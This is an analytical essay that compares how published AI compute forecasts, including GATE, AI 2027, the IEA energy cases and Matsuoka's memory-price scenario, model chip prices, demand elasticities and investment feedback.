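The software formula has the same form. θ sets the general productivity of research, and φ makes further gains harder as efficiency rises. The exponent λ is 0.14 in the paper's calibration, so doubling research spending would make efficiency grow only 10 per cent faster, at 77 rather than 70 per cent a year.

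GATE is a poor tool for estimating how a chip shortage would affect algorithmic progress, because software research in the model requires only money, not chips for experiments. A planner with too few chips can therefore keep improving software almost as fast as before.

### What fast expansion costs

The planner can't buy unlimited chips at the ordinary price. The amount it has to pay, *I*, is:

I = Q / (χ·a·H) × [(1 + a·i·H/Q)^χ − 1]

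The fraction i·H/Q is the year's new hardware as a share of the existing stock. The parameter *a* is the time over which the stock could double without severe extra costs, and its default is two years, based on how long chip factories take to build. The parameter χ sets how steeply costs rise, and its default is 4. Epoch AI chose a steeper curve than for ordinary capital because the chip supply chain is so hard to expand.

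| New hardware as a share of the stock | Average cost (ordinary price = 1) | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

These figures follow from the formula, but they don't match what happened in 2025. The stock of AI chips tripled that year, which meant adding at least 200 per cent, and buyers paid nothing like 39 times the ordinary price. The model's starting values offset much of this excess cost. Epoch AI starts with usable compute of about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, a tenth of one estimate of the world's total, and spending of $200 billion a year. That money would buy 20 times the initial stock without adjustment costs, but only 1.3 times with them, so the stock roughly doubles in a year after depreciation. The early growth in compute is therefore plausible, although the implied cost of each chip is not.

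Treating the cost of the last unit as the price gives an elasticity of supply of about 0.9 when new hardware equals 30 per cent of the stock and 0.5 when it equals 100 per cent. The elasticity approaches one-third for very fast expansion. This range is somewhat higher than the range of 0.1 to 0.4 for AI chips within a year.

A forecaster can simulate a supply shock by changing *a*. At the default setting, a planner that spends ten times the ordinary value of its existing stock gets 100 per cent more hardware. If *a* doubles to four years, the same budget buys only 64 per cent more. The planner would also revise its budget in response, which is the main advantage of this kind of model over a fixed spending path.

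In the formula, costs depend on the size of the purchase relative to the stock of installed chips, not on the number of factories, even though installed chips don't make new chips. After the stock doubles, the planner can buy twice as much hardware each year at the same unit cost. A war that destroyed half of TSMC's factories would change nothing in the formula unless the user also changed *a*. The formula also has no delay between paying for hardware and receiving it, and the planner can always get faster delivery at a higher price.

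### How much GATE invests

When Epoch AI announced the model in *GATE* (2025), the default run immediately put 20 per cent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI called this unrealistic. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gave a default of $25 trillion in AI investment in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output, followed by economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho thought that growth rate extremely unlikely. For comparison, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of about 0.7 per cent of world output in 2026.

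The planner invests so much because full automation would be very valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all their work. If automation were worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought automation forward by six months.

Potlogea and Ho then switched on GATE's optional add-ons. The R&D wedge represents companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research. With a wedge of 10, the planner believes only a tenth of each research dollar has any effect. The model computes the planner's whole investment plan under this mistaken belief, and the planner can't revise it, even as research turns out better than expected.

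The R&D wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. Judging by the equations, this is probably because λ is so low. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects efficiency growth to be divided by 10^0.14, or about 1.38, which makes it only 28 per cent slower. The wedge also doesn't change the benefits the planner expects from chips. The planner counts all the value the chips create, whereas a real company buying them worries about how much of that value its customers and competitors will get.

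The uncertainty add-on has a larger effect. In Potlogea and Ho's run, the planner thinks AI is equally likely to never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks or to eventually automate all of them. Adding this uncertainty to the R&D wedge cut the initial investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which is still more than 20 times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

The planner learns which possibility is true only when the largest training run passes the point where AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. In this add-on, the optimistic possibility is always true. Users can therefore simulate investors who are too cautious at first, but not the disappointment that a low case for compute needs, in which companies build data centres during a boom and then discover that AI has stalled.

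Potlogea and Ho's most pessimistic run also prevents people from moving out of automated jobs. Even then, the economy grows 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho don't know why investment in the model is so far above actual investment, but they suggest regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and investors' psychology among the possible reasons. They also suggest that the world may be investing too little.

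Epoch AI says that it does not treat GATE's predictions as its own forecasts and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Some results may come from errors in the software's search for the best plan. Changing a parameter slightly is a good test for such errors, because a large jump in the results suggests that the search failed.

### One planner instead of a chip market

GATE uses one planner instead of a chip market, so it doesn't model Nvidia choosing a profit margin, TSMC rationing its packaging capacity, or Anthropic and OpenAI bidding against each other. Epoch AI took this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how these markets work, and because a model with competing companies would be much harder to solve.

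This approximation may be reasonable. In a review of the paper, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that, apart from spillovers from research, a planner and a competitive economy choose the same investments if markets are sufficiently complete. Markets are complete when people can trade every relevant good and insure against every relevant risk. The cost of the last chip produced in GATE would then be its market price.

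Real chip markets are far from this. Suppose a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 to make sells for $25,000 (the first figure is invented). Buyers compare $25,000 with their expected revenue, whereas a planner would compare $10,000 with the chip's value to everyone. The $15,000 difference goes to Nvidia's shareholders and uses up no resources. GATE treats all adjustment costs as lost resources, so it can't distinguish a chip that is expensive because it is hard to make from one that is expensive because its seller has few competitors. With more sellers, the second chip would probably get cheaper, but the first would remain expensive.

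GATE's planner can also pay for chips out of the whole world's output, while an AI company has to persuade lenders and shareholders, who would receive only part of the benefit. Both differences make GATE's investment too high.

Competition could push the other way. Golub notes that if the winner of a market takes almost everything, companies may spend too much on research to improve their claim to the profits. They may also train similar models at the same time, which a planner would never do. He recommends adding taxes or subsidies on investment to represent such distortions, and says this would be easy. A forecaster could choose a tax that brings GATE's initial spending down to the real level, but that tax would also compensate for every other error in the model, and it might not stay constant.

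GATE is also harder to test because it doesn't produce paths for wages, interest rates or the rental price of a chip that could be compared with market data. It can't be used to predict which company gets the chips in a shortage. It is most useful for scenarios about the world's total compute over a decade or more, which gives the stock time to respond to investment.

### Spending by rule in Davidson's model

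Epoch AI took several of GATE's ideas from Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, published in 2023. These include the gradual automation of tasks as training compute grows and the "FLOP gap", the distance between the compute at which AI starts to affect the economy substantially and the compute at which it can do everything.

Davidson set spending by rule instead of calculating the most profitable amount. The shares of world output that go to AI compute and research grow at rates the user chooses, up to a ceiling. The shares grow faster once AI can automate a chosen fraction of tasks, which represents investors recognizing AI's potential. AI progress therefore affects spending by triggering this faster growth and by increasing world output. The faster growth rates don't depend on whether earlier investments were profitable.

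A budget set by Davidson's rule amounts to a demand elasticity of 1, so a chip shortage wouldn't change it. GATE's planner might spend more in a shortage because the missing chips are so valuable, or less because other investments now look better. Davidson's rule is easier to match to real spending, since the user can start with the actual budget and its recent growth. But the user has to decide how investors would react to a shortage before running the model.

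### Longer projects and waiting investors

Epoch AI's essay on lead times calls GATE's $25 trillion investment figure dubious and explains why real investment might grow far more slowly than in GATE. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and a mistake would be ruinous, so they are likely to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what each step earns before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower parts of the supply chain.

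| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The table roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate that the lead time grows by a year for every tenfold increase in compute. From about $170 million, the middle of the range for buying chips, to $300 billion is a little over three tenfold steps, and the lead time rises by four years. However, the essay later gives its figure as 8 months per tenfold increase, with 4 months as a plausible alternative, so it is not quite consistent.

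Delays add up when investors wait for each expansion to finish before starting the next. Suppose the first tenfold expansion takes one year, the second two and the third three. With waiting, a thousandfold increase takes six years, compared with three if investors start all three expansions at once. Longer lead times alone would delay the expansion, but growth slows this much only if investors also refuse to start the next project early.

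Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI, estimating that it had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and that this was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would be worth $1 trillion after a little over five years, or about ten with the longer lead times. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because developers can devote a larger share of their compute to training.

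Buyers don't seem to be waiting in 2026. They are signing long-term memory contracts and raising their spending plans, betting on demand they can't yet observe. The evidence for long lead times is therefore much stronger than the evidence that investors wait.

The essay gives several reasons why the slowdown might be milder. Investors could use better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Builders can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction. Robots might eventually speed it up too. Nobody has good data on how much time extra money can save, the quantity that GATE's adjustment costs are meant to represent.

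A forecaster can combine the two approaches by giving each chip order a delivery date that depends on project size and letting investment respond to returns. A sudden rise in expected revenue would then increase orders at once but compute only later. With GATE alone, the compute would arrive immediately, at a very high cost.

### Income and prices in an energy model

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* adds AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a model of the energy system that researchers use to project energy use and emissions over decades. The paper represents AI as a new industry that uses electricity to produce computing, measured in FLOP. The amount of computing depends on its price and on national income. The industry's electricity demand is that amount multiplied by the energy each operation needs.

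In the baseline, US AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly 10 per cent of the country's electricity. When the researchers changed the price elasticity from 0.7 to 0.2 or 1.2, electricity demand stayed within 5 per cent of the baseline. They also assumed that demand rises 2.5 per cent when income rises 1 per cent. Raising this income elasticity to 3.5 increased mid-century demand by about 150 per cent. They concluded that price-based policies alone would have limited effect.

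These results come largely from the design of the model. An elasticity affects demand only if the price changes. Raising a constant elasticity from 0.7 to 1.2 changes demand by 5 per cent if the price has moved by about 10 per cent, so the price of computing can't have moved much. That makes sense in GCAM because its scarce input is electricity, which is a small part of the cost of computing. The model doesn't include an HBM shortage or a packaging bottleneck that would push the price up.

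Income, however, changes substantially by 2050. If the economy grows to 2.5 times its initial size, raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 multiplies demand by 2.5, which is the 150 per cent increase the study reports.

The price elasticity of demand would matter far more in a chip shortage. If the price of computing rose to 1.7 times its old level, as in the short-run case with tripled demand, demand would fall by 10 per cent if the elasticity were 0.2 and by 47 per cent if it were 1.2. The study gives good reason to think electricity prices won't limit AI much, but it doesn't give good reason to think the same of chip prices.

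Income growth can't explain the present boom either. If world income grows 3 per cent a year and chip production grows 2.5x a year, income alone could explain the increase only if the income elasticity of demand were about 31. Companies are buying chips because AI has improved and because they expect it to earn more, and GCAM's demand equation includes neither cause. Its baseline therefore grows slowly, reaching 830 terawatt-hours in 2050, enough to run 95 GW of data centres continuously. The US probably had about 22 GW for AI at the end of 2025. At the current growth rate given in Europe 2031, 2.2x a year, that capacity would pass 95 GW in two years.

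GCAM also takes economic growth as given, so more AI doesn't make people richer. In GATE, AI raises output, which funds more investment in AI. This is why AI grows gradually in GCAM but takes up a quarter of the world economy in GATE.

### When a loop sustains itself

AI can also speed up its own development by doing AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws such processes as diagrams in which each arrow has an elasticity, and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. If 1 per cent better AI raises research output by 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent more research output improves AI by 0.5 per cent, the product is 0.4 and the process dies away. It would accelerate if the product were above 1.

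Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) ask whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years. The calculation supports leaving self-sustaining acceleration out of a compute scenario's baseline today, but gives weaker support for leaving it out of a scenario that extends into the 2030s.

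In the compute-spending loop, better AI raises revenue, higher revenue leads to more chip purchases, and more chips make AI better. In the two-curve model with *f* at 0.5, this loop has a strength of about 0.12 in the short run and 0.33 in the long run, when factories can expand.

Two loops that pass through the same quantity reinforce each other, and in a simple linear model their strengths add. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.7, an invented figure. If the spending loop has a strength of 0.12, the total is 0.82 and any initial improvement in AI eventually grows about 5.6-fold. If the spending loop's strength is 0.33, the total exceeds 1 and improvement sustains itself, although neither loop could sustain it alone. A scenario that models only research or only investment could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on both.

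Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, because AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving at the other work that most customers pay for. Narrow progress could therefore leave revenue almost unchanged, and the spending loop would stay weak unless investors paid for chips because they expected broader progress.

The loops also run at different speeds. Developers can use a better research assistant within weeks, whereas they can't put extra revenue to use until new factories are built.

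## Whether published scenario reports model these responses

Five questions help to establish whether a published scenario includes price and investment feedback:

1. Do the forecasters calculate the amount of compute from other quantities, or do they assume a path for it?
2. How do they combine several shocks?
3. Does a price for chips, memory or computing appear?
4. Do buyers buy less when that price rises?
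5. Does AI revenue or capability change later investment or chip output?

The third and fourth questions are separate because a forecast can include a price that doesn't affect the number of chips. For example, a forecaster might calculate a budget by multiplying a fixed number of chips by a cost per chip. The fifth question needs care because authors often discuss investors' reactions in the text but leave them out of the calculation.

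### Revenue and chip output in AI 2027

Dean describes his forecasts of chip production and ownership as "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario". This is nearly true of the production forecast, because the scenario adds only a small gain in chip efficiency in 2027.

He also projects what the leading AI company earns and what it pays for compute.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
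|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

The revenue figures extend OpenAI's recent growth at a gradually slowing rate. Dean derives the cost figures from the company's chips. Its compute grows 3.4x a year and computing power per dollar improves about 1.4x a year, so spending grows 2.4x a year. Revenue therefore has no effect on how many chips the company gets in the forecast. If OpenAI earned $70 billion in 2027, half the forecast amount, it would be $30 billion short of its compute bill alone, but its forecast compute would not change.

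Dean does consider revenue when he divides the world's chips among their owners. He expects Meta's share to fall from 12 to 9 per cent because its mostly open models will earn too little to justify faster expansion. He expects xAI's to rise from 2 to 9 per cent, partly because of its revenue. The world total stays at 100 million H100e throughout, so any chips that Meta doesn't buy go to someone else. That assumption is reasonable while demand for chips exceeds supply. But if all the developers earned less than expected at once, nobody would buy the surplus, and the forecast has no step that would reduce production.

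The only link from AI capability to the price of chips is in a footnote, where Dean expects AI's capabilities to dramatically increase competition for chips in 2027. This raises prices, so computing power per dollar improves by only 1.2x that year. He uses this figure to project costs, not production. In his production table, the cost of an H100e falls from $20,000 to $15,000 in the same year, a 1.33x improvement. The two figures may measure different costs, but the higher price evidently doesn't lead anyone in the forecast to buy fewer chips or build more factories.

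Leaving out the supply response has little effect on the forecast for 2027. AI systems in the scenario start to automate coding in March of that year, and the forecast ends nine months later, which is too soon for a new chip factory to be built.

The claim of independence is weaker for who owns compute and how they use it than for production. Dean assumes that the leading company will earn $50 billion a year by the end of 2026 and use AI to help design its own chips in 2027. He also assumes that Google will devote 90 per cent of its AI compute to developing general AI, up from about 30 per cent. These assumptions are part of the story, so someone who doubts it can keep most of the 100 million H100e but should reconsider the leading company's 20 per cent share.

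### Compute under a treaty in AI 2040

Under the treaty in AI 2040, the American and Chinese governments hold back research on algorithms while the world keeps building data centres. The amount of compute after the agreement is therefore largely a policy choice.

Restricting algorithms changes how many chips buyers want. If algorithms end up half as efficient as they would otherwise have been, the rebound effect works in reverse. Demand for chips rises to 1.41 times what it would otherwise have been if the elasticity of demand for AI work is 0.5, and falls to 0.71 times if it is 1.5. A forecaster who uses AI 2040's compute in a scenario with no treaty would also be adopting an unstated assumption about what companies can earn under a treaty.

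### Would more European data centres leave the world total unchanged?

Europe 2031 takes its world total from a forecast of supply and its regional shares largely from announced projects. It counts about 21 GW of European capacity by 2031 and about 24 GW of large projects in countries such as India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It gives China 15 per cent and the United States the remainder, a little under 70 per cent. If Europe failed to build its 21 GW, this method would assign the chips to another region, probably the United States.

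An alternative ending gives Europe 15 per cent of world compute instead of about 5 per cent. That would be about 56 GW, or 35 GW more than in the main scenario. The world total stays the same, on the grounds that chip factories are already nearly full.

This is a good argument about 2026, but the forecasters say most of the additional European capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031. Chip makers would have several years to respond to the extra orders, so the argument shouldn't rely on current capacity.

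The effect depends on whether Europe attracts data centres that companies would otherwise build in America. If so, total demand doesn't rise and the claim is correct. But Europe 2031 also expects Europe to buy American chips for its own sovereign projects, and some of that demand would be new. If all 35 GW were new, which is the upper limit, demand would be 9 per cent higher at any given price. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a long-run supply elasticity between 0.5 and 2, world compute would then rise by 3 to 6 per cent, or 11 to 23 GW. The true effect is probably much smaller, because much of the capacity would only move and because ASML can't expand quickly.

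The forecasters mention another exception in a footnote. If European sites could connect to power sooner, chips would spend less time waiting for it, though the forecasters aren't sure that Europe would be faster. The gain would be small. At 1.25x annual growth, the world adds about 75 GW in 2031, and Europe's 15 per cent share would be 11 GW. Connecting those chips three months earlier would put about 3 GW more into use at any one time.

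### What Epoch AI left outside its study

Epoch AI states in its 2024 study of training runs that "a thorough analysis of investment decisions is beyond the scope of this report". The study's calculation mostly leaves these decisions out, although it includes prices and demand in a few places.

Epoch AI's forecast of chip production allows for rising prices. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50 per cent a year. Epoch AI assumed that some of this growth would come from higher prices, since investors expected TSMC's profit margins to keep rising, so it estimated that the number of chips would grow about 35 per cent a year. This implies price rises of about 11 per cent a year. Epoch AI then applied what it called similar price increases to AMD's forecast of 70 per cent growth, which reduced it to about 60 per cent. Price rises of 11 per cent would have reduced it to 53 per cent.

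These figures helped set the study's range for production growth, so its supply forecast depends partly on how much two suppliers expected their customers to buy. If the suppliers underestimated demand, the study's supply estimate would be too low.

Epoch AI also estimated what it would cost to remove the power limit. Building and running gas plants to power an H100 would add as much as $6,000 to the cost of a $30,000 chip, or 20 per cent. By 2030, a dollar should buy eight times as much computing power, while each unit of computing should need a quarter of the electricity. Every dollar spent on chips would then require twice as much power, so the extra cost would rise to 40 per cent. Developers who badly wanted more compute could afford to pay this. But Epoch AI doubted that the grid could expand fast enough at close to that price, so its estimates don't include this response.

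Another missing response is a shift of power from other data centres to AI. By explicit assumption, AI gets only the power that other data centres leave over, although Epoch AI notes that cloud companies might give it more if it proved more profitable.

The study ends by discussing what might persuade investors, but this discussion doesn't change its estimated limits. A model that earned over $20 billion in its first year would be strong evidence, and the roughly $60 trillion paid in wages worldwide each year could justify spending trillions.

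### The IEA's four cases

The International Energy Agency forecasts data centres' electricity use rather than the number of chips. Its 2025 cases, described in *Energy demand from AI*, start from industry projections of server shipments, adjusted for the outlook for demand and supply. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. In the Base Case, they use 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035.

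| Case | How it differs from the Base Case | Electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, a more resilient supply chain, and more flexibility over where data centres go and how they get power | Over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Better software, hardware and buildings, with the same demand for digital services | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks and a tight supply chain | About 700 TWh |

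Lift-Off and Headwinds each combine a change in demand with a change in supply. The IEA reports only the combined result, so a reader can't tell how much of the 500 TWh difference between Headwinds and the Base Case comes from weak adoption and how much from bottlenecks.

In both cases, demand and supply move in the same direction, which makes it easier to leave out prices. If buyers want 1.45 times as many servers and makers can supply that many, the market clears at the old price, whatever the elasticities, and the quantity is 1.45 times the baseline. The price matters when demand is strong and supply is tight, or when demand is weak and supply is plentiful, and the IEA has no case for either.

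The two-curve formula gives a rough idea of these missing cases. Suppose that demand and supply can each shift by the factors in Lift-Off and Headwinds, and that electricity use is proportional to computing. The long-run elasticities are again 2 for supply and 1 for demand.

| Demand | Supply | Electricity in 2035 | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Lift-Off | 1,740 TWh | Unchanged |
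| Lift-Off | Headwinds | 1,280 TWh | 36% higher |
| Headwinds | Lift-Off | 950 TWh | 26% lower |
| Headwinds | Headwinds | 700 TWh | Unchanged |

The IEA's two outer cases therefore work quite well for a grid planner, since the missing combinations fall between them. But an investor would learn too little from them, because the IEA leaves out the combinations that change the price of computing.

The IEA's High Efficiency scenario omits the rebound effect by assuming that demand for AI and other digital services stays the same when they become cheaper to provide. If efficiency gains cut the whole cost of a service in proportion to its electricity use, a demand elasticity of 0.5 would leave electricity consumption at about 1,080 TWh instead of 970, and an elasticity of 1 would eliminate the saving. Better cooling would cause much less rebound than better software, because it lowers the electricity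 bill without reducing the number of chips a service needs.

There is evidence of this rebound in practice. The IEA reported in 2026 that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50 per cent in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the data centres would have had to perform at least 15 times as many tasks. Major AI providers reported only three times as many users, so much of the growth probably came from heavier uses such as agents and video. The lower cost helped make these uses affordable, although better models also made them more useful.

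### More investment, the same forecast

A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) projected 950 TWh for 2030, almost exactly the same as the earlier outlook. Yet the largest technology companies' capital spending had exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to grow by another 75 per cent in 2026.

The IEA concluded that tighter bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing made more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite the investment boom. A shortage of HBM had developed within six months, and the IEA expected it to last at least until the end of 2027. Some of the additional investment was paying for more expensive memory. In the two-curve model, demand had moved towards Lift-Off and supply towards Headwinds.

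The IEA doesn't give probabilities for the faster cases, so a forecaster can tell that they have become less likely but can't calculate by how much. A high case for 2027 should still no longer assume that the supply chain becomes more resilient just because spending is high.

Developers are responding to the shortage of grid connections by building their own gas plants, though this is expensive. To supply a data centre reliably, they need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site uses. IEA analysts expect such plants to power 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025 and turbines are now scarce too, so it isn't clear that a private gas plant will be ready sooner than a grid connection.

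The IEA sees a possible upside after 2030, because present investment may relieve the bottlenecks in chips and power. This implies that supply is more elastic in the long run. The IEA also warns that data centres now need so much outside finance that their growth will depend on investors' expectations of returns. Both responses are clear in the text, but the published description of the forecast contains no equation or rule for either.

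The update does estimate that faster growth due to AI could raise energy demand throughout the world economy by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. But the IEA doesn't describe the extra income as paying for more data centres, which is what happens in GATE.

The IEA's range is also too narrow to cover the other scenarios. Europe 2031 projects about 370 GW of AI data centres in 2031. If they drew 60 per cent of their capacity on average, as the Virginia utility Dominion reports for the data centres it serves, they would use about 1,940 TWh a year. That is more than all data centres use in 2035 in Lift-Off. Differences in how the two sources define capacity may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. A forecaster who treated Lift-Off as the highest plausible case would rule out Europe 2031's central case.

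### Growth rates chosen to fit a story

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in 2025 to help policymakers prepare for different outcomes. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that either happen or don't, such as AI systems speeding up AI research threefold or an international agreement restricting dangerous models. These nine factors have 512 possible combinations. The researchers removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

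They left several causes of compute growth out of the nine factors. They called an end to the chip shortage, a Chinese move against Taiwan and a world recession "upstream" because these act by changing other factors, and rapid adoption of AI "downstream" because it depends on what AI can do. Leaving these out avoids counting one cause twice, but it also means the method never systematically combines a change in chip supply with a change in demand.

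The filtering differs from a cross-impact analysis, which would give each combination a probability. The researchers dropped cases in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that these were plausible but less useful for policy. They also chose not to assign likelihoods to the final scenarios, so a forecaster cannot infer how likely rapid compute growth is from the number of scenarios that include it.

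The researchers chose compute growth to fit each story. The second column below gives the initial annual growth of the largest training run, and the third gives the factor that reduces this growth over time.

| Scenario | Initial growth per year | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5x | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3x | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25x | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25x | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5x | 0.9 |

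Without any slowdown, the largest run would grow 16-fold in three years in Plateau and 43-fold in Take-off. The slowdown factors widen the gap.

Unlike most other forecasters, these researchers let disappointing AI reduce later compute. In one version of Plateau, a very large training run in 2027 brings limited returns, and developers train no new large models in 2028. In a version of Big AI, companies concentrate on selling products and want less compute for training. These are investment responses, but the researchers set their size by judgement, so a reader can't change the return on the 2027 run and calculate how later compute would change.

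The upper limits come from Epoch AI's 2024 study and AI 2027, so agreement between these scenarios and either source is not independent evidence about how much compute will exist. Europe 2031 also starts from Dean's forecast, so an error in it could appear in three scenarios that look separate.

### A scenario with memory prices

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) comes closer to a market model. Satoshi Matsuoka, of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, asks which owners of AI chips will recover their costs if memory remains expensive.

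He measures the cost of moving a petabyte of data between a chip's memory and its processor, because this movement often limits how fast a chip can produce tokens. He divides the chip's hourly cost, which includes depreciation over four years, electricity and operations, by the data it moves per hour. For an Nvidia GB300 bought in 2026 for $55,000, the result is $0.174 per petabyte. This is 3.2 times the $0.054 for an H100 that its owner has already paid for, since depreciation no longer counts for the older chip.

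Memory prices affect the results through the price of later chips. In one branch, memory prices return to normal from 2028, and a new accelerator costs $64,000 in 2029. In the other, the shortage lasts until 2030, and the same chip costs $86,000. Under Matsuoka's other assumptions, the higher chip price raises the cost per petabyte by about 29 per cent, from $0.072 to $0.093.

The model also includes a rule that, where electric power is limited, an owner should replace an H100 when a new chip would earn more per watt. In the branch with normal memory prices, this happens once customers pay more than about $0.11 per petabyte. Expensive memory delays the replacement. The rule makes investment respond to price, but only at the level of individual owners.

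Matsuoka assumes both supply and demand for the industry as a whole. Announced projects expand capacity 2.6-fold by 2029, while demand for tokens grows at a chosen rate and the data moved per token falls 30 per cent a year. If token use doubles every year, demand for data movement grows 1.4-fold a year (2 × 0.7), or 2.7-fold in three years, which is about enough to use the new capacity. If token use grows only 1.5-fold a year, owners would use only about 45 per cent of it.

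Matsuoka's model is a useful test of whether the announced projects can pay for themselves, but in it higher prices don't reduce token use and poor returns don't stop construction. He says he holds capacity fixed to expose the imbalance, and that companies would really build more in the best cases and cancel projects in the worst. In his best case, demand reaches twenty times capacity by 2031, which can't be a forecast of the market because prices and supply would adjust. If demand at the old price were twenty times capacity, and the elasticities of supply and demand were both 1, price and quantity would each rise about 4.5-fold.

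His results would also change if investors acted on them. He finds that chips bought in 2027 recover their costs in every case he tests, while those bought in 2026 do badly if prices for the best AI models stay high, and those bought in 2028 or 2029 do badly if those prices fall. Buyers who believed this would shift their orders from the other years to 2027. The extra demand would raise chip prices that year and reduce the advantage he found.

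The evidence on token demand is weak, as Matsuoka explains. Published figures suggest that token use is growing four- to sevenfold a year, but these figures include AI summaries that Google adds to searches when users did not request them, tokens sold below cost, and agents that read the same text repeatedly. Companies also tend to publish token counts only when they are impressive. Matsuoka estimates that underlying growth is two- to threefold a year. That range includes his break-even rate of about twofold, so the paper's central question remains open.

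He gives his five scenarios probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, including 25 per cent for a crash in which AI computing becomes a cheap commodity. These probabilities are his judgements, not results of the model. He also gives 12 per cent to a split between American and Chinese technology, but notes that this could happen within several of the other scenarios, in which case the five probabilities shouldn't add up to 100 per cent.

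Matsuoka, the only author, developed the models, figures and drafts with Anthropic's Claude. Comments from OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to the criticism of the demand data and to a lower estimate of the probability of a crash. He discloses this, takes responsibility for the judgements, and notes that both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. The main cost figures follow correctly from the formula and inputs he publishes. The scenario probabilities are harder to check and deserve much less weight from forecasters.

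### The answers compared

In the table, "left out" means the authors say they omit a response. "None found" means the published account doesn't describe the response, which is weaker evidence of omission because a spreadsheet or program could still include it. The table excludes AI 2040 because its compute depends on a treaty.

| Forecast | Source of the compute path | How shocks combine | Price | Demand responds to price | Revenue or capability changes investment or output |
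|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (Dean) | Calculated from packaging and memory capacity | Growth factors multiplied along one path | Yes, to project costs | None found | Changes companies' shares, but not through a formula; no effect on output found |
| Europe 2031 | Assumed slowdown, checked against lithography | Two regional splits of the same total | None found | None found | None found |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Calculated from physical limits | Simulation with correlated inputs | Yes, in chip volumes and power costs | None found | Left out |
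| IEA, 2025 cases | Based on projected server shipments | Demand and supply move together in two cases | None found | None found | None found in the calculation; discussed in the 2026 update |
| Centre for Future Generations | Growth rates assumed for each story | Yes-or-no factors combined and filtered | None found | None found | Yes, by judgement |
| Matsuoka | Assumed from announced projects | Price, demand and efficiency cases compared | Yes, two assumed paths | None found | Left out for total capacity |

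None of the six reports includes a chip price that rises when demand exceeds supply and then reduces purchases. Dean comes closest to including the price rise, in his footnote about 2027. The Centre for Future Generations has the clearest response to disappointing AI but includes no prices. Matsuoka includes detailed prices but keeps capacity fixed.

### Reasons for leaving feedback out

Few of these authors explain directly why they omit feedback. They say they keep their forecasts simple so that readers can follow them, because data are scarce, and because supply can't change much in the time available.

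Simplicity is an advantage because anyone can recalculate Dean's production figures or Matsuoka's costs and replace a number they dislike. GATE, which does calculate investment, is much harder to check, and its default results are far from actual spending. But a forecaster can include prices without modeling the whole economy, because the two-curve formula fits in one row of a spreadsheet. Transparency is therefore a better reason to leave out GATE's planner than to leave out prices.

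The lack of data is a better reason to use wide ranges than to omit a response. Dean warns that public information about compute is scarce and uncertain, yet he estimates how much manufacturing difficulties will slow production. The Centre for Future Generations chooses five growth rates by judgement. Assuming an elasticity of 0.3 is no more speculative than these numbers. Leaving the elasticity out also requires a guess, because a fixed path for chip output implies that the elasticity of supply is zero. The investment response is harder to estimate, and a forecaster could reasonably show results with and without it.

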